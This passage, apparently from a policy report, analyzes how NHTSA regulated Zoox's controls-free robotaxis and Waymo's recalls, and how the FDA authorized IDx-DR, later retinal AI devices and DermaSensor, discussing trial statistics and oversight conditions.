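The monthly reports matter because a fleet of a few dozen vehicles will have few serious crashes, so a short period without one proves little. Harsh braking and calls for human help happen much more often, so they can reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt. NHTSA set the threshold for harsh braking at half the acceleration of gravity or 95 percent of the vehicle's maximum, whichever was lower. Braking at half the acceleration of gravity would stop a car going 25 miles per hour in a little over two seconds. Because Zoox also had to report each vehicle's mileage, the agency could calculate rates per mile and see whether they were falling.

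Zoox compiled all of these reports itself, as Nuro had, but NHTSA had more ways to check Zoox's. The company had to keep video of every event in the monthly report for at least four months and supply it on request. It also had to give NHTSA any police reports it obtained and the safety reports it sent to state and local authorities, and let the agency inspect the vehicles. These checks would not readily reveal an event that Zoox left out altogether.

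Under one condition of the permission, Zoox could run no more than 50 vehicles at once until it had filed reports covering a full month, supplied certain figures for August, and met with NHTSA. This was a mild restriction, since the inquiry had covered only 64 vehicles. The public text redacts the name of the August figures and gives no standard that the evidence had to meet. After the meeting, Zoox had only to "reasonably" consider the agency's feedback, so the limit could end without NHTSA saying it was satisfied. The agency's real protection was its power to change, suspend or revoke the permission at its discretion.

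When the permission ended, Zoox would have 15 days to prove that it had exported or destroyed the vehicles, or to certify that they would stay off public roads.

### The case for equal safety

On August 22, 2025, less than three weeks after receiving the demonstration exemption, Zoox applied for a Part 555 exemption that would let it run a commercial service. It asked to build up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, the most the law allows. According to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026), it relied on the equal-safety basis: compliance would prevent it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as a compliant one. The request covered parts of eight standards, and Motor1's *Zoox Can Start Charging For Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis In Las Vegas* (2026) lists what NHTSA eventually waived:

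| Standard | Requirement waived |
|---|---|
| 103 | Windshield defrosting |
| 104 | Windshield wipers |
| 108 | Some lighting rules |
| 111 | Mirrors and rear visibility |
| 135 | Manual brake controls |
| 201 | Sun visors |
| 205 | Certain limits on windshield abrasion and distortion |
| 208 | Placement of airbag warning labels |

Most of these items help a human see or operate the car. The last standard governs how well a vehicle protects people in a crash, but Zoox needed relief only from its rules on where warning labels go and still had to meet its main requirements. GM had needed relief from parts of 16 standards for the Bolt. Zoox's task was easier, partly because NHTSA had since rewritten the crash-protection rules to account for vehicles without manual controls.

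Braking shows how the equivalence argument works. Standard 135 requires a brake pedal, so the robotaxi fails the standard however quickly it stops. Zoox answered that it had designed the vehicle so that no human could ever drive it. The pedal in an ordinary car carries the driver's instruction to the brakes, but it would add nothing in the robotaxi because software sends the braking instruction electronically.

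A tester can still trigger the brakes electronically and measure the stop as usual. Zoox described this kind of substitution in 2022, when it changed only how the controls were applied. Zoox also said that independent braking and an active suspension improve the tires' grip and shorten stopping distances, and that backup systems keep the vehicle safe if a component fails. If the measurements confirm this, a robotaxi without a brake pedal stops at least as well as a car with one.

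This argument about brakes is sound, and NHTSA is well equipped to check it, but it does not address when the vehicle brakes. In March 2025 Zoox had recalled its driving software because it sometimes "incorrectly anticipated a collision and braked unnecessarily hard", as NHTSA recorded when closing a separate investigation. The hard braking raised the risk of a rear-end collision. Strong brakes do not fix this fault and could make a mistaken stop more abrupt. Zoox had already corrected it with a software update by November 2024.

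Zoox's argument on rear visibility resembled the one NHTSA had accepted from Nuro. Standard 111 requires mirrors and a rearview image so that a driver can see behind the car. Zoox's vehicle carries ordinary and heat-sensing cameras, radar and lidar, with overlapping fields of view that cover all 360 degrees. The software receives this information continuously, so monitoring the rear does not interrupt monitoring the road ahead. Since the vehicle can travel in either direction, the sensors must cover both ends well enough for driving forward.

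Sensors can collect more information than three mirrors, but the mirror standard relies on the driver to recognize a child behind the car. When software replaces the driver, somebody also needs to establish that it recognizes what the sensors detect, and the standard contains no test for this.

MEMA (2026), a trade association of vehicle suppliers, cited earlier government work on cameras that replace mirrors to support the visibility case. These cameras can widen the view and shrink blind spots, but they display images to a human driver, so the evidence is only indirectly relevant to a vehicle whose software interprets the images.

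Zoox supported its application with nine appendices and described the capabilities of its driving software. NHTSA then sent questions about the vehicle, the software and the planned operations. In January 2026 Zoox answered them and supplied documents for emergency crews, including a response guide, training material and a rescue sheet. The company asked for parts of its material to remain confidential, and the agency published redacted versions.

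### Support and objections

NHTSA opened the application for comment in March 2026 and received 120 comments. Supporters included the free-market R Street Institute and the Consumer Technology Association (2026), which represents technology companies. MEMA, whose members make sensors, lights and brakes, said it does not usually comment on individual exemptions but wanted to encourage the use of exemptions for new designs. It argued that supervised vehicles on real roads would produce data for better standards. It also asked NHTSA to explain clearly how it judges whether an unconventional vehicle is equally safe.

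The Transportation Trades Department (2026), a federation of transport unions within the AFL-CIO, urged the agency to refuse. It said Zoox had not adequately explained how passengers would get out after a crash or system failure, in what conditions the vehicle could operate safely, or how the company would keep hackers away from the controls.

Without manual controls, nobody on board can move a stalled vehicle out of traffic or away from a fire. This is a more direct consequence than difficulty escaping, because removing the steering wheel does not by itself trap anyone inside. The union federation's other two concerns apply to any driverless car, so addressing them only in Zoox's application would leave out most robotaxis. That was partly the federation's point, since it wanted NHTSA to write enforceable rules for the whole industry.

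Its legal objection was harder to dismiss. NHTSA warns in its own guidance that exemptions do not excuse noncompliance just because compliance would be "inconvenient or inconsistent with the manufacturers' preferred vehicle design". Zoox could presumably have fitted wipers that no one needed. On a strict reading, then, the standards kept Zoox only from selling its preferred design, not from selling a safe vehicle. NHTSA adopted a looser reading when it granted the exemption. That reading is more sensible, since unneeded wipers would not make anyone safer, but it lets almost any new design easily pass the first half of the legal test. The decision then depends almost entirely on whether the vehicle is equally safe.

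If NHTSA approved the application, the federation wanted it to require Zoox to keep operational control of its vehicles and obtain approval before expanding the conditions in which they run. Zoox would also have to report malfunctions, remote interventions, and instances of vehicles bunching together or losing their connection. The federation also wanted Zoox to disclose information about its safety staff and not market the vehicles to public transit agencies.

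### The commercial exemption

NHTSA announced on July 30, 2026 that it had granted the application. The decision took about 11 months, compared with 16 for Nuro's much simpler vehicle. The exemption is effective from July 31, 2026 through July 31, 2028 (NHTSA, 2026).

Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, said the agency could state "pretty clearly" that the robotaxi's systems exceeded the equivalent requirements for a compliant vehicle. He added, according to Carrier Management, that the agency still wanted assurance that the software would drive properly. NHTSA had therefore reached a conclusion about the systems that replaced the missing equipment, but it would keep monitoring how well the software drove.

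Under the exemption's terms, Zoox must report crashes, inappropriate stops on the road and other safety incidents, and supply data on how its software performs in service. It cannot sell the vehicles to the public. Its remote operators must all be in the United States, and it must publish maps of where the vehicles are running. NHTSA can adjust the terms based on how the vehicles behave, and Morrison said it could withdraw the exemption if it saw "major safety issues". The terms meet some of the union federation's requests, particularly on incident data and continuing control over operations.

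The exemption also has what NHTSA calls an enhanced oversight condition. Under this condition, operational authorizations set where and how exempted vehicles may run, and NHTSA can change them. It issues the first authorization with the exemption, so the company can start work immediately, and can issue a broader one as the software improves.

NHTSA adopted this method because fixed terms had slowed its decisions. When one set of conditions had to last for a vehicle's whole life, staff had to anticipate what the software might be able to do years later. Now they can limit their review to what it can do at the start. The agency modeled the approach on its demonstration program, under which it had already handled more than 40 applicants operating in over 130 cities.

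The method suits software that changes every few months, and lets NHTSA respond quickly if a problem appears. But it moves important decisions to a less public stage. Before NHTSA granted the exemption, anyone could comment on whether Zoox's vehicle needs wipers. A later decision to let it run faster, in another city or in worse weather may matter far more for safety, and NHTSA can make it by letter, though the agency says it will publish these letters.

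The second reform was guidance on what to put in an application. When reviewing past applications, NHTSA had spent much of its time asking for missing information. The guidance explains how the agency assesses each legal basis and the public interest. It has a separate part for ADS vehicles, in which most of the requested information about driving is optional. The reform was meant to reduce delays like the one in Zoox's case, where NHTSA opened the comment period more than six months after the company applied.

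A third change applies to existing vehicles. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, reported that a new interim rule lets vehicles qualify even if they were built before the exemption. Without this rule, a company moving from a demonstration to a commercial service might have to retire its first vehicles and build identical ones. Holland & Knight also reported that NHTSA was reviewing a request from Robomart, which makes a driverless low-speed delivery vehicle.

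Meanwhile, NHTSA has reduced its reporting requirements for ADS vehicles in general. In June 2025, it narrowed its standing order on crash reports by dropping some types of crash that it had seldom followed up. Companies must still report most of the crashes they had to report before.

### Smoke and fares

On June 20, 2026, while NHTSA was considering the application, a Zoox vehicle apparently drove into an emergency scene where smoke from a fire obscured the view (Barmann, 2026, *Zoox Recalls Autonomous Taxis After One Drives Into Active Smoke and Fire*). Zoox recalled its whole fleet of 105 vehicles in July to update the software, saying that the vehicles might fail to detect heavy smoke, especially at active emergencies.

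The incident exposed a weakness in operating limits, which depend on the system or its supervisors noticing that a limit has been reached. NHTSA's August 2025 letter had already barred Zoox from running the vehicles in heavy smoke. Staff can comply by suspending service when smoke is forecast or a wildfire is visible. But when a vehicle comes upon smoke unexpectedly, the software has to recognize it before anyone can comply, and this software might not.

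That same month Morrison wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders, and told them to fix it immediately. NHTSA granted Zoox's exemption before the end of July. The two decisions are consistent if the exemption concerns equipment, since having equipment such as a windshield wiper would not have stopped the vehicle from entering the smoke. They also show how much the agency relied on supervision after approval, rather than on proof beforehand that the software could handle such scenes.

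The federal decision left state and local approvals in place. Zoox had been giving free rides in Las Vegas, San Francisco, Austin and Miami, and it chose Las Vegas for its first fares. On August 5 it said it would begin charging the following week (Reuters' *Amazon’s Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week* (2026)). Riders would pay a base fare plus charges for distance and time. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Zoox to Levy Fares, in US First for Controls-Free Taxis* (2026), no vehicle without controls had previously carried paying passengers in the United States. In September Zoox began offering rides between the Strip and Harry Reid International Airport, the first airport it had served (Fox Business' *Zoox launches robotaxi service at Las Vegas airport* (2026)).

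Zoox had 105 vehicles at the time of the recall, and the exemption now allows it to build as many as 5,000 over two years. The statute sets the annual cap, which does not change with the vehicles' record, whereas the demonstration letter's limit of 50 vehicles depended on a month of reports. NHTSA would have to use the operational authorization to restrict a poorly performing fleet.

### Waymo and the steering wheel

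Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, runs a far larger robotaxi fleet without any of these conditions. Its current vehicles are conventional cars with steering wheels and pedals, so they need no exemption, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*.

Nearly all of Waymo's problems in 2026 were failures of driving judgment. In June it recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into freeway construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). On November 11 the California Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit to bar its driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, by Potter, reports that cars had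 repeatedly entered active work zones and that a widely shared video showed one trying to pass police who were holding back traffic.

The order applied only in California, but Waymo suspended freeway trips everywhere. It had been offering them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Later that month it issued two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. One was for cars that entered closed freeway lanes, and the other was for cars that failed to stay stopped when police signaled by hand (Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counted 11 entries into closed lanes and reported that Waymo had not yet found a final remedy.

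This shows that the need for an exemption has little to do with the risks that have troubled regulators most. If Waymo removed the steering wheels from its cars without changing the software, it would need NHTSA's permission, would have to accept any conditions the agency attached, and could add only 2,500 vehicles a year, even though the cars would be no more likely to drive into a construction zone than before, and no less. The evidence doesn't show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which Carrier Management also covered, found that they crash less.

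California could act quickly because it requires a permit for driverless operation, whatever equipment the car carries. The state could restrict the one activity that had gone wrong, and let Waymo keep serving city streets, without proving that a part was missing or waiting for a recall. NHTSA can now restrict Zoox in a similar way through an operational authorization, but it has no such authorization to amend for Waymo, whose fleet is more than 40 times the size of Zoox's at the July recall. Morrison has said that the agency expects to produce the first federal safety standards for automated driving by the end of the Trump administration. Until then, federal regulators will most closely supervise companies whose cars have no steering wheel.

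## IDx-DR, an AI that detects eye disease without a specialist

In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina and decides whether a person with diabetes should see an eye doctor. It was the first AI system the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the images. NHTSA later exempted Nuro's and Zoox's vehicles without ruling on how well their software drove, but the FDA had to evaluate IDx-DR's decisions because the device provides nothing else. The agency therefore relied on a trial in ordinary clinics, with accuracy targets fixed in advance.

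IDx-DR detects diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the blood vessels of the retina. More than 24,000 Americans lose their vision to it each year, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). Treatment works best when doctors find the disease early, often before the patient notices anything wrong. But fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye exams as often as guidelines recommend. IDx, an Iowa company, wanted to move the test to the primary care offices these patients already visit.

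### From photograph to referral

A clinic staff member takes two photographs of each eye and sends them to the company's server. The software first checks the image quality. If it is too low, the software prompts the staff member to retake the photographs, and eventually to widen the pupils with drops. Separate detectors then check for signs of disease, such as small hemorrhages and fatty deposits, and another algorithm combines their outputs into a single result.

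The doctor sees one of two messages, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*: either the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye care professional, or the test was negative and the patient should return in 12 months. The cutoff follows medical guidelines, which recommend yearly checks for people with no or mild disease and a specialist's evaluation for anything worse.

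The authorization covers only adults with diagnosed diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and only one camera model, the Topcon NW400.

### De novo classification in practice

No device on the market gave a screening decision without a clinician, so IDx had no predicate to compare its software with. The company requested de novo classification on January 12, 2018 and received it 89 days later. The dates appear in *IDx-DR*, a page by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics that also reproduces the FDA's decision summary.

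The FDA encourages developers to seek its advice before they file a request. Once the request arrives, staff check that it is complete and that no device of the same type already exists. If they need more evidence than an informal exchange can supply, they pause the review, and the developer has 180 days to answer in full before the FDA treats the request as withdrawn. The agency can also inspect the developer's facilities and records, and treats the request as withdrawn if the developer refuses. It aims to decide within 150 days, not counting pauses, although the law allows only 120.

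If the FDA grants the request, the developer can start selling the device immediately. The agency posts its order and a summary of the evidence, and publishes the special controls in the Federal Register. Publishing the controls can take years. According to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, the special controls for IDx-DR's device type entered the regulations in January 2022, almost four years after the FDA authorized the device.

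The 89-day review was quick partly because IDx had designed its trial with the FDA's input on the targets, statistics and study plan, and had enrolled its first patient a year before filing.

### The trial

Between January and July 2017, IDx enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites across the United States. Staff with no experience of photographing eyes took the pictures for the software after four hours of training. A certified photographer then used a different camera to take wider, three-dimensional images of each participant's eyes, along with a scan that measures swelling in the retina. These went to the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, a long-standing authority in eye research, where three experts graded the photographs without seeing the software's answers. The majority grade was the reference for judging the software.

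IDx paid for the trial and is among the authors' affiliations, but it could not adjust the software as results came in. One outside contractor locked the software before enrollment and kept the images and results away from IDx until the end, while another managed and audited the data. Nuro's evidence for its delivery vehicle had no comparable protection, because Nuro chose and ran the 12 simulated scenes itself.

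Of the 900 participants, 819 had both a result from the software and a grade from the reading center.

| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% | 85% |
| Specificity | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% | 82.5% |
| People who got a result | 96.1% | 94.6–97.3% | 80%, in the usability plan |

The trial could pass its formal statistical test without proving that the software met the 85 percent sensitivity target. The test only required ruling out a sensitivity under 75 percent and a specificity under 77.5 percent, and the trial did both comfortably. The best estimate of sensitivity exceeded 85 percent, but its confidence interval extends below that, so the true figure could be lower. Abràmoff and colleagues also considered 40 people whose reference grade was missing. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have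 been 80.7 percent, which misses the target but still passes the test.

An almost identical version of the software had detected 97 percent of the cases in a laboratory collection of images. The reading center's wider images could reveal disease outside the software's field of view, and newly trained staff take worse pictures than professional photographers. A regulator that had accepted the laboratory figure would have expected the software to miss 3 cases in every 100 instead of about 13.

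The FDA did not require IDx-DR to match a human specialist. In three earlier studies, ophthalmologists examining the eye directly found 33, 34 and 73 percent of cases, judged by the same grading scale. Those studies involved different patients, so they don't prove the software is better than a doctor, but they suggest the 85 percent target was demanding by human standards.

The trial left some doubt about whether all groups benefit equally. Among people with complete results, accuracy did not differ significantly by race or sex. But 47 percent of people without complete results were Black, compared with 28 percent of those with them. The paper reports no significant racial difference between the two groups, though a gap that large would rarely arise by chance in groups of this size. Cloudy lenses were also far more common among people without complete results.

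### Missed cases and false alarms

In the trial, 198 of the 819 people had more than mild retinopathy. That is 24.2 percent, although the paper prints 23.8. The software found 173 of them and missed 25. It also wrongly flagged 65 of the 621 people without the condition. Scaled up to 1,000 patients who get a result, the counts are:

| | Software refers | Software does not refer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
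| More than mild retinopathy | 211 | 31 | 242 |
| No or mild retinopathy | 79 | 679 | 758 |
| Total | 290 | 710 | 1,000 |

About 27 percent of the referrals would be false alarms, and about 4 percent of the people who tested negative would have the disease. Given the confidence interval for sensitivity, the device could plausibly miss 21 to 44 cases. Roughly 40 more people would get no result because of poor images. Under the device's label, clinics should retest or refer them, which is sensible because 10 of the 33 people in the trial who got no result for this reason had the disease.

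An ordinary clinic would see less disease than the trial did, because partway through, the investigators began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar to get enough cases to measure sensitivity. Among participants recruited without this filter, about 19 percent had more than mild retinopathy. At that rate, and with the trial's adjusted accuracy figures, the software would miss about 25 cases per 1,000 people tested, and about 31 percent of its referrals would be false alarms.

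Most of the missed cases were less urgent ones. In the photographs, only one of the 25 showed disease that threatened vision. The retinal scans, which can detect swelling that photographs miss, raised the number of missed vision-threatening cases to four out of 51.

In its decision summary, the FDA reasoned that a case the device missed could still be caught later, because retinopathy progresses slowly and patients should be tested again. Some patients would also see an eye doctor for their yearly exam. A false alarm would only send someone to an exam that guidelines recommend anyway.

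The point about yearly exams is weaker than the rest because many patients skip them, which is the main reason for putting the device in primary care. A negative result might make some of these patients even less likely to go, and missed exams could leave other diseases undetected. Eleven participants had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software did not flag six of them. It was not designed to detect glaucoma, and its label warns doctors to have patients checked separately.

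### Special controls

The special controls require any maker of a "retinal diagnostic software device" to:

- document the algorithms, the effect of camera hardware, cybersecurity, and how the system handles failures;
- supply clinical data on sensitivity, specificity and how often positive and negative results are correct, with confidence intervals, under realistic conditions of use;
- measure how much results vary between operators and between cameras;
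- provide a training program, and test its effect on how well people use the device;
- write a protocol defining which technical changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness;
- label the device with its trial results, its limits, and a warning that patients need follow-up care.

None of the special controls sets a minimum accuracy. The 85 percent target was set for IDx's trial and did not become part of the regulation. The controls also do not require a company to measure accuracy once clinics start using the device. General rules require manufacturers to report injuries and malfunctions, but a missed case may not come to light for years, and a clinic may never connect it with the test. By contrast, NHTSA required no comparison with other vehicles beforehand for Zoox's demonstration fleet, but it did require monthly reports on every harsh stop.

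### Later entrants and the 510(k) route

A company with a similar product can now use premarket notification, usually called a 510(k) after the section of the law. It must show that its device has the same intended use as the predicate and that any technical differences raise no new questions of safety or effectiveness. The FDA describes this as less burdensome than a de novo request. Innolitics' *PIB · Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device* shows that the agency had authorized four companies' products of this type by August 2026, including IDx's.

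| Device | First authorized | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | April 2018 (de novo) | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| EyeArt | August 2020 | 92.9–100%, across four groups | 85.2–92.0% |
| AEYE-DS | November 2022 | 92–93%, in two trials for a 2024 version | 89–94% |
| iPredict-DR | July 2026 | 85.6% | 91.8% |

These figures come from separate trials with different patients, and EyeArt's count eyes instead of people, so they do not rank the products.

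These companies still needed a clinical trial under the 510(k) route, because the special controls require clinical data. Eyenuk, which makes EyeArt, had begun its trial before any predicate existed and designed it for a de novo request. After the FDA authorized IDx-DR, Eyenuk used the results to show equivalence instead, according to its summary on Innolitics. It no longer had to persuade the FDA that software could detect eye disease without a specialist, or propose the controls that would make such software safe.

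IDx-DR's trial still influences how newer systems are tested. For iPredict-DR, the newest, iHealthScreen used the same reading center as IDx and much the same design, with 871 people in the main analysis. The FDA (2026) cleared iPredict-DR in July after a review of about seven months, longer than IDx-DR's de novo review. The confidence interval for iPredict-DR's sensitivity runs from 80.3 to 89.7 percent, so its accuracy is similar to IDx-DR's and about as uncertain.

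Its results were less consistent than IDx-DR's when staff repeated the test. Three operators photographing the same eyes got matching results 91 percent of the time, against a target of 80 percent, while IDx-DR's results agreed 99.6 percent of the time in its own study. The gap may be smaller than it appears, because the two studies counted agreement differently and IDx-DR's had only 24 participants. But the comparison points to a weakness of the 510(k) route, which requires each new device to be similar enough to an earlier one. Without a fixed minimum, a series of acceptable small differences could slowly lower the standard. Four products are too few to tell whether that is happening.

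### Approving changes in advance

After an update, diagnostic software might detect more disease in one group of patients but less in another. To address this risk, the protocol that IDx submitted in 2018 allowed minor changes but required a new 510(k) for any that might significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

The company, by then called Digital Diagnostics, went through that process for an update in 2021. The new version gave staff on-screen guidance for taking the photographs and better feedback on image quality. The company tested whether untrained people could use it but supplied no new clinical data, and the FDA agreed that the changes did not affect clinical performance. According to Innolitics, the clearance came about six months after the date on the company's summary.

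A predetermined change control plan is meant to avoid such delays. The developer describes the specific changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, what results the new version must achieve, and what could go wrong. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and if it agrees, the developer can make those changes without another submission, provided it follows the plan. For example, a maker of retinal software might get advance approval to add a second camera if the software reached a stated sensitivity on a new set of images. A change outside the plan would still go through the usual review.

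NHTSA's operational authorizations for Zoox also allow the software to improve, but the agency decides on each expansion when the company requests it. The FDA's method is faster for the developer but relies more on the plan's tests being good, because nobody at the agency reviews the results before the new version reaches patients.

Most developers do not yet use these plans. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counted 86 AI devices that the FDA authorized between April and June 2026, and only 12 of their records mentioned such a plan. All but two of the devices came through the 510(k) route.

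### Use since 2018

Authorization did not guarantee that clinics would buy the device. A primary care office needs a camera, staff time and a way to get paid. American clinics can now charge for the test under 92229, a billing code for AI eye screening, as Medical Device Tech's *AEYE Health Eye Screening Approved* noted. Digital Diagnostics, which has renamed its product LumineticsCore, accepts legal liability for the software's results by contract. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, calls this arrangement innovative but exceptional. The arrangement should reassure family doctors who have no training in reading retinal images.

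The same review cites the manufacturer's claim that more than 1,000 clinics use the system, but this figure does not show how many patients they test. Over 30 million Americans have diagnosed diabetes, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI in the detection of diabetic*, so 1,000 clinics would each have to test 30,000 people a year to reach them all. Even with competing products, autonomous screening probably reaches only a small share of the people who need it.

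Cheaper equipment could help. In April 2024 the FDA cleared a version of AEYE-DS that works with a handheld camera, and AEYE Health reported that more than 99 percent of patients in its trials got a result (Retinal Physician's *FDA Clears AI Device for Portable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*). *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026), a paper with authors affiliated with AEYE Health, reports on three trials of the system with over 1,200 patients. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes Digital Diagnostics' 2023 test of its own handheld version at eight primary care sites, but Innolitics' list of authorizations does not include that product.

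There is less evidence from routine care than from trials. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that EyeArt detected 95.7 percent of cases needing referral in 30,405 consecutive screenings in England's national program. That is encouraging, but an established national service may take better photographs than an American clinic whose staff have had a few hours of training.

### Detection and eyesight

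An accurate test can save a patient's sight only if the patient then sees an eye doctor who confirms the disease and treats it in time. IDx's trial compared the software with expert graders and did not follow participants to see whether fewer of them went blind. Larger studies of accuracy cannot show this either. Bhaskaranand, Ramachandra and colleagues (2019) tested EyeArt on images from 101,710 patient visits in *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System*, but they too compared the software's answers with those of human graders.

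The FDA's defenders can reply that researchers had already shown that regular exams and early treatment substantially reduce vision loss from diabetic retinopathy. A test that finds the disease should therefore help whether a person or a program reads the image. Because the disease progresses slowly, a trial that measured eyesight directly would have to follow many people for years, and patients would go without the device in the meantime. Abràmoff and colleagues limit the argument to diseases with this kind of evidence. They point out that early detection of glaucoma lacks the same support, so an equally accurate glaucoma test would have a weaker claim to authorization.

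This reply justifies the FDA's decision to accept accuracy as the main evidence, but it depends on patients acting on the result. Suppose that half of 1,000 people with diabetes would have a yearly eye exam without the device. At the trial's disease rate, about 121 of the 242 people with more than mild retinopathy would then see an eye doctor. If the device replaced those exams and tested everyone, it would refer 211 of the 242. At least 57 percent of those 211 would have to see an eye doctor to match the 121 seen without the device. If people also kept having their usual exams, as the label advises, the device would help even if a much smaller share of those referred followed up.

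In the ACCESS randomized trial, which *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* summarizes, offering autonomous AI screening to young people with diabetes raised the share who completed a screening to 100 percent. The participants were younger than the adults for whom the FDA authorized IDx-DR, and completing a screening does not mean a patient gets treatment. Clinics could learn much more by counting how many referred patients see an eye doctor, which would take months instead of years. The special controls require a warning about follow-up care but do not require anyone to collect that number.

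## DermaSensor and the FDA's Breakthrough program

In January 2024 the FDA authorized DermaSensor, a handheld device that helps family doctors decide whether to refer a patient with a suspicious skin mark to a dermatologist. The FDA required its maker to keep testing the device after sales began, because the main trial had included very few melanomas in people with darker skin. The special controls for IDx-DR did not require its maker to measure accuracy in routine use. Both devices had Breakthrough designation, the FDA's faster review for promising devices. Since December 2025 the agency has gone further with a pilot called TEMPO, which lets some devices reach patients before the FDA authorizes them.

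### Promise and proof

A company can request Breakthrough designation at any time before it applies to market its device. The device must promise better treatment or diagnosis of a serious condition and meet at least one of four other criteria. Cardiovascular Business' *Cardiovascular device approvals continue to lead the FDA's Breakthrough Device Program* lists these four: the device uses breakthrough technology, no approved alternative exists, it has significant advantages over existing alternatives, and its availability is in patients' best interest.

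The FDA asks companies seeking Breakthrough designation to describe the device, its proposed use and its regulatory history, and to explain how it meets the criteria. The agency aims to answer within 60 days. The device must be past the concept phase, according to Morgan Lewis' *Breakthrough Devices Around the World* (2026), but the company need not have finished the main trial testing whether it works.

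A designated company can hold short, focused "sprint" discussions with FDA staff, agree on a trial protocol in advance, and discuss a plan for collecting data, some of which can wait until after the device goes on sale. But the law firm Morgan Lewis warns that this close contact can lead to stricter evidence requirements and more complex trials, which small companies may struggle to afford.

Breakthrough designation does not lower the standard for authorization. DermaSensor received the designation in May 2021, according to Medical Device Network, and the FDA received the de novo request in February 2023. The request relied on four clinical studies of the finished device. Even with priority, the FDA took 344 days to decide, compared with 89 for IDx-DR.

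By June 30, 2026, the FDA had granted 1,320 Breakthrough designations, and 210 designated devices had reached the market. At the end of 2023 the totals were 933 designations and 95 authorizations, so authorizations more than doubled in two and a half years while designations grew by about 40 percent. The public rarely learns about refusals, because the FDA generally cannot disclose a request before it authorizes the device, and a company has little reason to announce a refusal.

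Of the 25 designated devices that the FDA authorized in the first half of 2026, 15 came through the 510(k) route, eight through premarket approval and two through de novo classification. A device can be a "breakthrough" and also substantially equivalent to one already on sale, because an advantage over existing products is enough to meet one of the Breakthrough criteria. The 510(k) route typically does not require clinical trials, according to Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls* (2026). A buyer therefore can't assume that a Breakthrough device has been through a trial like IDx-DR's.

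### A second opinion for family doctors

To use DermaSensor, a doctor places a fiber-optic tip on the skin. The tip shines white light into the lesion and collects the light that scatters back. Software compares the pattern of scattered light with those of earlier lesions and displays either "Monitor" or "Investigate Further". An "Investigate Further" result comes with a score from 1 to 10, and a higher score means a closer resemblance to cancer.

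The authorization covers use by physicians who are not dermatologists, on lesions they already find suspicious, in patients aged 40 and over. Unlike IDx-DR, DermaSensor only adds to the doctor's judgment. The FDA therefore wanted to know both how accurate the device was and how seeing its result changed doctors' decisions.

Innolitics' *DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc* reproduces the FDA's summary of the evidence. In the main trial, DERM-SUCCESS, 30 primary care physicians at 22 sites in the United States and Australia examined 1,579 lesions on 1,005 patients. They scanned and biopsied every lesion, and two to five specialist pathologists confirmed each diagnosis. Neither the physicians nor the patients saw the device's results. A biopsy examines the tissue itself, so it was a more direct reference than the graded photographs in IDx's trial.

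The pathologists found 224 high-risk lesions, a group that included three kinds of skin cancer and 19 highly atypical moles.

| | Device alone | Physicians alone |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95.5% | 83.0% |
| Specificity | 20.7% | 54.2% |
| High-risk lesions missed, of 224 | 10 | about 38 |
| Harmless lesions flagged, of 1,355 | 1,074 | about 621 |

The device caught about 28 high-risk lesions that the physicians would have missed, but it also raised about 450 more false alarms, or about 16 for each additional lesion caught. The results were nearly the same among patients aged 40 and over, the group for which it is authorized.

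### Why the FDA accepted the false alarms

The trial had two main targets. The device had to find a larger share of high-risk lesions than the physicians did, and its sensitivity and specificity had to add up to more than 100 percent. The latter was very easy to meet, because a device that flagged lesions at random would total 100 percent, however many it flagged. DermaSensor's total was 116 percent, and the physicians' was 137 percent. A secondary target required sensitivity above 90 percent, roughly what published studies report for dermatologists. None of the targets set a minimum specificity.

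The FDA called the low specificity acceptable because missing a cancer, particularly a melanoma, is much more dangerous than a false alarm. It also reasoned that doctors would treat the result as one piece of information among several.

Doctors could catch more cancers without any device by referring more patients. The FDA estimated in its summary that if physicians lowered their referral threshold until they caught 95.5 percent of high-risk lesions, they would correctly clear only 9 percent of the harmless ones, while the device cleared 20.7 percent. DermaSensor therefore adds some information, but not much.

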